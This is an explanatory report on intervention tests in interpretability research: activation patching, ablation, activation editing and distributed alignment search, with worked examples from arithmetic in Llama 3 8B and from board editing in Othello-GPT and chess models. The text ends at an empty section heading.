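# Intervention tests for internal algorithms and world models in language models

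## The question and the experiments used to test it

An intervention test checks a hypothesis about the mechanism inside a language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The experimenter runs the model on an input, changes some of the numbers it computes along the way, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Quite different mechanisms can give the same answers, so the answers alone rarely show which one a model uses. Researchers have used intervention tests to study how models do sums, produce legal moves in board games and keep track of events in a story.

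### The dispute over form and meaning

Much of this work stems from a disagreement about what a network can learn from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that it cannot learn meaning. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a language model trains only on form, so its training data contain no signal from which it could learn that relation, and adding more text doesn't change this. Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers and becomes very good at predicting their replies. It can pass for one of them in small talk, but when the other asks how to fight off a bear with a couple of sticks, it can't give a useful answer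 because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears.

The same paper contains a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Bender and Koller had GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced eight, and they judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and three other models that complete sums such as "226 - 68 =" correctly without fine-tuning on arithmetic. Bender and Koller's larger argument still stands, though, because a correct answer does not show how the model produced it. They had also allowed that computer code can supply some grounding if it includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and one could say the same of web pages full of worked sums.

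*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which studies a network that predicts Othello moves, describes the sceptical position in terms of "surface statistics". On this view, the network has absorbed many correlations between symbols but has no model of the process that produced them. The opposing view is that the network has a world model, an internal state that tracks the situation generating the data and that the network uses to make its predictions. The difference matters in practice because correlations that held in the training data may fail on inputs unlike it.

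Evidence for a world model in this sense would not refute Bender and Koller outright. They considered the objection that a network's internal representations might count as meaning, and answered that these lack an interpretation in the world. A network could track every disc on an Othello board and still have no connection to a physical board. The experiments address the narrower and more easily checked questions of whether the network tracks such a state internally and whether its output depends on it.

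### Four ways to get an answer right

Take "226 - 68 =", with the answer 158. There are at least four candidate explanations for a model that gets it right.

The model might have stored this sum as an entry in a memorised table. Llama 3 8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, and that range contains 501,501 subtractions with a non-negative result. A network with eight billion parameters might have room for a table of that size, but its training text would have to contain the entries.

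A language model might use a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that each cover some inputs and together produce the answer. One rule that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B favours every number from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. No single rule of this kind can pick out an answer such as 158, but enough of them combined can.

The model might run an algorithm, a single procedure that works for the whole class of inputs. In column subtraction, for example, you borrow a ten, take 8 from 16, borrow again, take 6 from 11, and so on.

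The model might instead track a world state. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses the example of a chest that contains a key. After the sentence "You pick up the key", the chest is empty, although the text doesn't state this, and a coherent story cannot then have someone take an apple out of it. A model that tracks the situation has an internal representation that changes from "contains the key" to "empty", and the model's later predictions depend on that change.

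These explanations can overlap. Anyone doing column subtraction relies on a small table of memorised facts like 16 − 8 = 8, and a network might use heuristics to work out the state of a chest or a chessboard.

Careful behavioural tests can rule out some explanations. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a network with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 only on records of up to 200,000 chess games, with each move written as a starting square and an ending square. This notation makes it possible to test whether the network tracks the board. If the network is given the first six moves of a game and then "f1", where a white bishop stands, its next prediction should be an ending square for that bishop. If it predicts g1, it has apparently not tracked that the piece is a bishop. If it predicts g2, it has failed to account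 for the piece already there. In a variant, training sometimes included the name of the moving piece, so a prompt could name a piece and the network would predict its starting square. With the largest training set, this network always gave the square of a piece of that type that could legally move. It is hard to see how a network could do this without tracking the pieces somehow. But Toshniwal and colleagues did not look inside the network, so they could not tell what form the tracking took.

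### The parts of a transformer

The models in this report are transformers, which first split text into tokens, the words or fragments of a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B splits "226 - 68 =" into four tokens: the first number, the minus sign, the second number and the equals sign. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

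A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, which a sum needs because the model predicts the answer at the equals sign while the numbers sit further back. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position by itself. It consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

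Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the input, and vᵢ is a vector fixed during training. An active neuron thus pushes the residual stream in its own fixed direction. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities. "Activation" can refer to anything computed along the way, from a single neuron's value to a whole residual-stream vector.

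### Probes and their limits

The simplest way to look for a fact in a network's activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation x as its input and outputs a guess about the fact. The linear version is

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of learned weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The network itself stays fixed while the probe trains. Nikankin and colleagues trained such probes to read the answer to a sum from every layer and position of Llama 3 8B. They succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward, which suggests where in the network the answer first takes shape.

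Li, Nye and Andreas presented their work as an empirical reply to Bender and Koller. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, BART and T5, on text-adventure games and on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, then used probes on them. In the games, a probe on T5 got every fact right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 74.5% for a control probe on a network with random weights. Even a random network preserves a good deal of information about its input, so only the margin over the control counts as evidence. The margin was wider when the probe had to get an entire situation right, at 53.8% against 11.3%. The probes did much worse on the beakers, getting at most 14.3% of entire situations right.

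Even a large margin does not show that the model uses the information a probe decodes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who throws block letters into a pond and then decodes the word from the ripples. This could work with good enough apparatus, but it would give no reason to think that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a probe at the equals sign might decode that 226 is even, although no later layer uses that fact. To find out whether the model uses it, Millière and Buckner turn to the interventionist account of causation from the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Neuroscientists go to great lengths to approximate such interventions, whereas in a neural network the experimenter can read and overwrite every variable.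 Li, Nye and Andreas did intervene, altering the representations directly and reporting predictable effects on the text that followed.

### Activation patching with two sums

The most common intervention is activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention. It needs a base prompt, whose run the experimenter alters, and a source prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of "226 - 68 =" as the base and "21 + 17 =" as the source.

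1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save its activations. The answer here is 38.
2. Run it on "226 - 68 =" and note the probabilities of 158 and of 38.
3. Run it on "226 - 68 =" again, but at one chosen place, say the MLP output of layer 20 at the equals sign, overwrite the activation with the saved one. The later layers then compute with the foreign value.
4. Note the two probabilities again.

Writing h_b for the activation in the base run and h_s for the one in the source run, the intervention is simply

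h_b ← h_s

When the chosen activation is the entire residual stream at that place, this is whole-state patching. To measure what the patch did, Nikankin and colleagues average two relative changes, the gain of the source answer and the loss of the base answer:

E = ½ × [ (P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158) ]

P is the probability before the patch and P′ is the probability after it. If 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.05, then E = ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5. Most of that score comes from 38, even though it is still a very unlikely answer, which is a weakness of ratios of small probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends using the difference between two logits instead, which here is z = logit(38) − logit(158). If z is −6 on the base prompt and +8 on the source prompt, swapping the entire prompt raises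 z by 14, and a patch that raises z to +1 produces half of that change.

Whether a patch can distinguish the candidate explanations depends on its location. If the experimenter copies the whole residual stream at the equals sign after the last layer, the answer becomes 38 under every hypothesis, because the output depends on nothing else. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a patch at this point has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Copying the second number's vector before the first layer is equivalent to asking for 226 − 17, so any model that can subtract should answer 209.

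The informative places to patch are in between. If the model works digit by digit and stores the answer's tens digit separately, patching only that digit should turn 158 into 138, which is the answer to neither prompt. If the model looks up whole sums in a table, it has no separate tens digit, so no such patch would work. If it uses a bag of heuristics, patching the neuron for "between 150 and 180" reduces support for 158, and equally for 157 and 163. One such patch should hardly matter, but errors should appear once enough of the neurons have changed. The hypothesis that the model tracks a state gives no distinctive prediction for a sum, so testing it requires a story. Patching in the state of the chest from a run in which nobody has picked up the key should make sentences about taking the key out likely again.

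Both answers in this pair of sums end in 8, so patching a stored units digit would change nothing, and one might wrongly conclude that the model stores no such digit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the general point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. The obvious remedy is to use many varied pairs, and Nikankin and colleagues drew theirs from 100 prompts per operator. The choice of measure can also hide effects. E follows only 158 and 38, so a switch to 138 would appear only as a loss for 158.

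The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a wrong-answer run into a right-answer run shows which components are necessary, and copying the other way shows which are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one has no effect, so both look unimportant. If the answer needs both, repairing one in a corrupted run does not restore the answer. The first case occurs in real models, where "backup" attention heads partly take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

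### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution and requires no second prompt. The experimenter sets the activation to zero or to its average over a set of inputs:

h ← 0  or  h ← h̄

Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing a component's output with its average slightly better justified than replacing it with zero, since zero has no special significance for a network. Both kinds of ablation are less precise than patching because they disrupt everything the component did. In an addition problem, that might include detecting that the prompt is arithmetic.

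Its main use here is to test a circuit, a subset of components that someone proposes as the machinery for a task. The experimenter keeps the circuit, replaces everything outside it with averages, and sees how much of the task performance remains. That share is the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

The full score is the score of the intact model, and the empty score is the score of a model in which every component has its average value. Nikankin and colleagues calculate the score by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, so it is 1 whenever the model is right. If the full score is 1.00, the empty score is 0.40 and the circuit alone scores 0.94, then F = (0.94 − 0.40) / (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.90.

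Faithfulness does not measure how often a circuit answers correctly. For a single prompt, a score of 0.94 means that some other token has a higher logit than the correct answer, so the circuit in the example gets the sum wrong despite a faithfulness of 90%. For the same reason, the average faithfulness of 0.96 for the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B does not mean that the circuit answered 96% of sums correctly. Faithfulness also does not show how a circuit works, since the whole model, treated as its own circuit, has a faithfulness of exactly 1.

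### Activation editing

Patching can only install values that some other prompt produces. With activation editing the experimenter writes in a fact of choice, using a probe as the guide. In the simplest version the probe supplies a direction d that stands for the fact, and the edit is x′ = x + αd, with α setting the strength. Li, Hopkins and colleagues, whose probe was not linear, used gradient descent:

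x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x

B′ is the situation that the experimenter wants the activation x to encode, and L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from it. Each step changes x slightly to bring the probe's output closer to B′. The update rule is the same as in ordinary training, except that the probe stays fixed and the activation changes. Editing one layer is often not enough, because later layers also draw on earlier positions that still encode the old situation. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer upward.

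They then compared the model's output with the correct output for the edited situation and counted the errors. For a sum, one could change the encoded second number from 68 to 17 and check whether the model outputs 209. A match is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, since it shows that later layers respond to the same encoding that the probe reads. But an edit can produce an activation that the network would never compute by itself.

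### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole activation replaces everything it encodes, and patching one neuron assumes that a fact sits in one neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with that assumption on a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

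h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  and  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This is right for all four inputs. Now suppose that h₁ stores the first input. Patching h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should then give "true". The sum actually comes to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". The network does keep the two inputs apart, but it spreads each of them over both neurons. Rotate the axes by 20 degrees and each input has an axis to itself. A swap along the first of those axes brings the sum to 1.88, and the answer is "true".

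Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. The experimenter writes down a causal model, which is a small program with named intermediate variables, and picks a place in the network where one variable might reside. The patch is

h_b ← h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors, and PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the two runs that lies along them. If P covers every direction, this is the same as whole-state patching. Gradient descent adjusts P to make the patched network's output match the causal model's output when the causal model's variable is set to its value from the source. The network's weights do not change.

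The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the causal model's. If the variable is "second number" and 83 of 100 patched runs give the predicted answer (209 for the pair above), IIA is 83%. A network can be right on every input and still score below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes such a network for the same true-or-false task, which disagrees with the causal model in 6 of the 32 possible patches, for an IIA of 81.25%. Terminology varies between papers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA as its "faithfulness metric", although IIA is a different quantity from the ablation-based F.

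Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. DAS located the two intermediate comparisons with an IIA of up to 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These scores were measured on the same input pairs used to train DAS. Later work, such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), uses held-out pairs, which is safer for a learned method. Geiger and colleagues also ran a control on networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because such a large space contains many accidental mechanisms that DAS can exploit.

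A hypothesis can also get a perfect score when it names the wrong variable. In the language model BERT, after fine-tuning on a reasoning task, DAS found a part of the state that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search split that part almost perfectly into two, each encoding the identity of one of the words. BERT had stored the words themselves there and had not yet computed the relation between them. The comparisons in the object-matching network did not split this way.

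### Five questions to put to each case

1. Can a probe decode the fact better than a control can, such as the same kind of probe on a network with random weights?
2. Does changing the encoded fact change the output as predicted? Naming the new answer in advance, as with 209 or 138, makes for a much harder test than seeing 158 become less likely.
3. Do unrelated outputs stay put? An edit that moves one chess piece should leave the legal moves of a distant, unaffected piece alone. If they change too, the edit may have done general damage.
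4. How much of the behaviour does the proposed mechanism explain? Faithfulness and IIA both bear on this, as long as one remembers what each of them counts.
5. Does the mechanism hold on inputs unlike the training data? A memorised table has no entry for a sum it has never met, and a heuristic may misfire outside the range where training shaped it. An algorithm, or a state with correct rules for updating it, should carry on working.

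## Othello-GPT: editing the board inside a move predictor

Toshniwal and colleagues had argued from behaviour alone that a network trained on chess moves must track the pieces. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues trained a similar network, a small transformer called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a simpler game. They used probes to find the board in its activations, then changed single discs on that internal board and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. This is still the best-known experiment of its kind, and researchers were repeating and extending the edits as late as autumn 2026.

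### The game

In Othello, two players place discs that are black on one side and white on the other on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, with discs of the same colour diagonally opposite each other, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

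A written record of an Othello game lists only the squares played. The occupied squares are easy to work out from this list, because discs never leave the board. Whether a move is legal also depends on the discs' colours, which are harder to work out because a disc may have flipped several times.

### Legal moves from move lists alone

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input indicates that square C4 lies directly below B4. Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Strategy therefore doesn't help predict the next move, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

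On games it had not seen, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on a much smaller collection of human championship games, had a rate of 5.17%. Most later work uses the first network. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites evidence that the championship copy can respond differently to the same board depending on the moves that led to it.

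The 0.01% figure slightly understates the network's errors because it counts only the move the network rates most likely. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the random-game network gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It stayed low but rose as the games went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

To test whether the network had memorised its training games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5. Black has four possible first moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), so this excluded a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised move sequences cannot explain its performance. Some of the test boards may have occurred in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position. But the network never receives a board as input, so it would still have had to determine that two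 different lists of moves lead to the same position.

### What the first probes found

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. Always predicting "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Linear probes did better, but their error was at least 20% at every layer. On a network with random weights, their error was already about 27%, so training had apparently added very little that a linear probe could find.

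Probes with one hidden layer, by contrast, had an error of 1.7% at layer 7, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe at that layer of the random network.

However, a nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, not the model, might have worked out the board. The same probe failed on the random network, which also contained traces of the moves, and this partly answers the worry. But training might have put the moves into a form that was easier for the probe to use without assembling them into a board, and comparing accuracies can't rule that out.

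### Changing one disc

Each intervention test consists of an unfinished game, one occupied square and a new colour for its disc. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to edit the activation at the latest move until the probe classified the disc as the new colour, and repeated the edit at every later layer.

In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but the probe found the original colour again after the next layer, so they had to repeat the edit. After a few repetitions, the network stopped restoring the original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. It also notes that editing a single layer had an effect in the original experiment, though a smaller one.

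The starting layer also matters, and layer 4 worked best. Edits that start too early disturb layers in which the board representation has not yet formed. If they start too late, the probe decodes the new board, but too few layers remain for the predicted moves to change.

The opening of a game shows what a successful edit should do. Suppose black plays C5 first, so the input is that single token. Black now has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, white has one on E4, and it is white's turn. In the diagram, letters name rows, numbers name columns, and plus signs mark white's legal moves. On the right, the disc on D5 has changed from black to white.

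```
        real board                edited board
      3   4   5   6             3   4   5   6
  B   .   .   .   .         B   .   .   +   .
  C   .   +   ●   +         C   .   +   ●   .
  D   .   ●   ●   .         D   +   ●   ○   .
  E   .   ○   ●   +         E   .   ○   ●   +
  F   .   .   .   .         F   .   .   +   .
```

White could originally play C4, C6 or E6. With a second white disc on D5, three more moves become legal: B5 traps the black disc on C5, D3 traps the one on D4, and F5 traps the one on E5. C6 stops being legal because the disc it would have trapped is now white. C4 and E6 stay legal because their lines don't pass through D5. So the edit should change the legality of only B5, D3, F5 and C6.

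Li and colleagues scored each edit by taking the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, here five. They counted the illegal moves among these predictions and the legal moves missing from them. If the network's top five were B5, C4, C6, D3 and E6, there would be two errors, because C6 is illegal and F5 is legal but missing.

They tested 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable in legal play and another 1,000 that led to unreachable ones:

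| Edited positions | Errors per case, no edit | Errors per case, after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so this measure counts every mistake as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases therefore means about 60 illegal moves in total, and at least about 940 of the edits produced exactly the right set.

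The unreachable positions are the stricter test. The edited board in the diagram is unreachable because after one move black always has four discs and white always has one. No training game can have contained that board, so the network cannot have memorised which moves follow it. With a reachable position, the edit might just move the activation towards one that some other game would have produced, and the network would then predict whatever usually follows in that game. Activation patching can't be used for this test because it needs a source prompt that produces the desired state, and none exists for an unreachable position.

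An unreachable board can still contain patterns that occur in many games, such as a white disc with one black neighbour and an empty square beyond it. The network might therefore pass this test by applying either one general rule to the board or many local ones.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They flipped each disc in turn inside the network and measured how much the probability fell for the move it had ranked highest. In the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in a row, only the nearest one mattered. This follows from the rules, because if a disc further along changes colour, the move still traps a shorter line. In the championship network many other discs also mattered, as expected if it had learned to predict good moves and not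 just legal ones.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can read the board from the same trained network when each square is labelled by its relation to the player about to move: mine, yours or empty. These probes were 90.9% accurate at the first layer and up to 99.6% accurate at later layers. Linear probes never exceeded 75% accuracy when the labels were black, white and empty. The original paper's conclusion that the network represented the board nonlinearly "in an essential way" therefore depended on the choice of labels.

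The relabelling makes sense because the network has to predict moves for both sides. When the labels are "mine" and "yours", the same rule for legal moves applies to both players. A network that used black and white would need two versions of the rule.

The mine-or-yours code also explains the linear probes' 75% accuracy. A black disc counts as "mine" when black is about to move and as "yours" one move later. A linear probe has fixed weights, so if it reads the "mine" direction as black, it is right on black's turns and wrong on white's. It can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it gets all of those right and half of the others by chance, it should score around 76%. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the mine-or-yours code with information about whose turn it is, which would explain why the nonlinear probes did so well.

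Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edit. Instead of taking repeated gradient steps, they added one vector, the probe's direction for the square's new content, to the residual stream at each layer. White is to move in the diagram, so changing D5 from black to white means adding the "D5 is mine" direction. On 1,000 test cases, this left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which Li and colleagues had not tried.

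This largely answers the worry about nonlinear probes. A linear probe only takes weighted sums, so it has little capacity to compute flips itself, and the rest of the network responds to the direction it finds. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also reported near-perfect edits.

A high probe score still needs a baseline, even for a linear probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing it with what simple features of the input already predict. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, made this kind of comparison after training a new Othello network of the same size. A linear probe on the move list alone made 79% fewer errors than always guessing each square's most common content, and a linear probe on the trained network's activations made 97.5% fewer.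 So the network makes substantially more of the board linearly decodable, but much of the board can already be decoded from the move list.

An edit could also be incomplete if the network kept a second copy of the board elsewhere in the same activation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for this by removing the probe's directions from the activations at layer 5 and training a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than chance on the paper's measure, compared with 99.4% for the original. There was no second linear copy at that layer, although a nonlinear one remains possible.

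In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on several variants of Othello with different rules. Probes fitted to one variant could edit the board in another almost as well as that variant's own probes, so the networks apparently reuse much of the same board representation across variants.

### Where in the network the edits work

Editing many layers at once is effective, but it makes it hard to tell which layers use the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, therefore edited one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, ran the network on the game with B, and changed the activation to encode the board that A would have produced. If the edit works, the network's scores for the following move should resemble those it gives after A.

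These edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had essentially no effect, although the probes were most accurate there. Brodjian and colleagues found the same pattern in their own network, where edits along the linear probe worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onward. By the late layers, the network still holds an accurate record of the board but has already used it to work out the legal moves, so changing it comes too late.

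Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the effect weakens late in the game because the network switches to simpler cues once few moves remain. Their experiment measured only the size of the effect, so it didn't test that explanation directly.

They also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones, but editing the board representation did not make the predicted moves match the new board. The one-layer networks therefore do not appear to use the board information that a probe can decode from them. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

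### Games whose boards can be read but not edited

Brodjian and colleagues asked whether the rules of the game affect how easily one can edit the board. They changed only the rules, keeping the architecture and training procedure fixed. One variant lets players place a disc next to any of their own discs, including diagonally. Another keeps the standard placement rule but removes flipping, and a third makes both changes.

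Each edit's score ranges from −1, when the predictions still match the unedited board, to +1, when they match the edited one. The score covers only squares where the edit should change whether a move is legal. The probe columns give the share of the simple guesser's errors that a linear probe eliminated.

| Rules | Probe on bare move list | Probe on trained network | Edit score, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
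| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 |
| Place beside own disc, with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Place beside own disc, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 |

Probes could read the board in every variant, but only standard Othello gave clearly successful edits with this method. The bottom row, with standard placement and no flips, is the easiest to explain. Every game in that variant fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so the square alone determines the disc's colour. The network therefore doesn't need to represent colour separately, and its training data never included a white disc on a "black" square.

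The third row is more surprising because the legal moves there do depend on colour. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a small network to produce an activation from a board, then overwrote the activation at one layer with its output. This method failed too when they trained the small network on positions from all stages of the game, but reached +0.86 when they trained it for one particular move number. A failed edit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, since Othello-GPT could respond to the colours and the linear probe edits had failed to change them.

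Their explanation is that a network keeps only as much of the history as it needs for prediction. Under the full rules of Othello, few summaries simpler than the board may work equally well, so the network learns to represent the board. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the trend across the four games. It also suggests that Othello was a fortunate choice for the original experiment.

### Separating squares from colours

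The linear code consists of 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. Nothing in such a list shows that "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours" concern the same square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content. It also learns a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix B, and scores the claim that square s has content c as

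score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes. The vectors for squares also reflected the layout of the board, although neither the network nor the probe was given information about which squares were adjacent. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares on the board, a far higher share than in control probes that Lee and colleagues trained on artificial activations.

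To edit a disc, Lee and colleagues replaced the old content vector with the new one inside B and converted the difference back into a change to the activation. Errors fell almost to zero on 1,000 positions, including when they changed several discs at once. Ordinary linear edits did just as well. For both methods, they searched over a range of edit strengths separately for each test case, so the scores are best-case results. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and colours as separate parts. The edits confirm that the combined directions affect the moves, which would be true whether or not the network separates squares from colours.

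### Larger language models, and chess

Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters and was not trained on ordinary text. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest had about seven billion parameters. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they were trained on few games.

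Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a simple mapping that would align one model's internal representations with another's. For GPT-2 and BART, the similarity after alignment reached 93.1% on the random games. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it is correlational because they did not edit activations to test whether the shared structure affects the predicted moves. The models' representations might also be similar because both models read the same move lists, not because both represent a board. The aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games, and models with that much training still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on random games. The result shows that different architectures learn similar representations, but the causal evidence still comes from the small networks.

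In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested linear edits on chess, a harder game than Othello. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games, then used a probe's directions to erase the piece on the square that the network rated most likely as its next token. The edit raised the share of the network's probability on moves that would be legal without that piece from 41% to 88.8%. A random vector of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged in almost 99% of cases, so the effect depended on the edit's direction, not just its size.

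The remaining 11% is a real shortfall, since the unedited network puts 99.7% of its probability on moves that are legal on the actual board. Much weaker edits had little effect, and edits more than ten times as strong produced nonsense.

Davis and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to break activations down into many separate features. Edits based on these barely improved on the 41%. A linear probe needs someone to name the concepts in advance and supply labelled examples. That is easy in a board game, where the rules define the squares and pieces, but ordinary language has no such list of concepts. Sparse autoencoders might have supplied one, yet they did not produce usable edits even for chess.

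## How Othello-GPT works out the board

The edits show that Othello-GPT's predicted moves depend on an internal board, but not how the network builds it. It might use one general procedure that works for any square in any game, or many local rules that are each right most of the time. It might also have ways to predict legal moves without using the board. Since 2023 researchers have traced what individual attention heads and neurons contribute and have switched some of them off. They can now explain several parts of the computation, but not all of it.

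### Why the network can't replay the game

A person with a list of Othello moves would set up a board and play through them. Each step combines the previous board with the next move:

board(t) = update(board(t − 1), move(t))

To find out which discs the 30th move flips, you need the colours after the 29th, which depend on the colours after the 28th, and so on back to the start.

Othello-GPT can't replay a full game move by move because it has only eight layers. An attention head can use what earlier layers computed at previous moves, but not what its own layer or later ones computed there. Suppose the fifth layer finished the board for move 20. The sixth layer could use it to work out the board after move 21, the seventh could continue to move 22, and the eighth could reach move 23, but no layers would be left for move 24. Nanda and colleagues note that a full replay would need 60 layers,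 one for each move in the longest game.

The network therefore has to work out many flips at once, with incomplete information about earlier ones. This doesn't rule out a general procedure. Some adding circuits in computers work out all the carries in parallel, with each logic gate checking only a few bits. Viewed one gate at a time, such a circuit looks like a collection of local checks, but one short description generates all of them and the sum is always right. So finding that each of Othello-GPT's neurons handles a small part of the board isn't enough to rule out a general procedure. It matters more whether the neurons' rules are exactly right and together cover every case.

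### Which squares are empty

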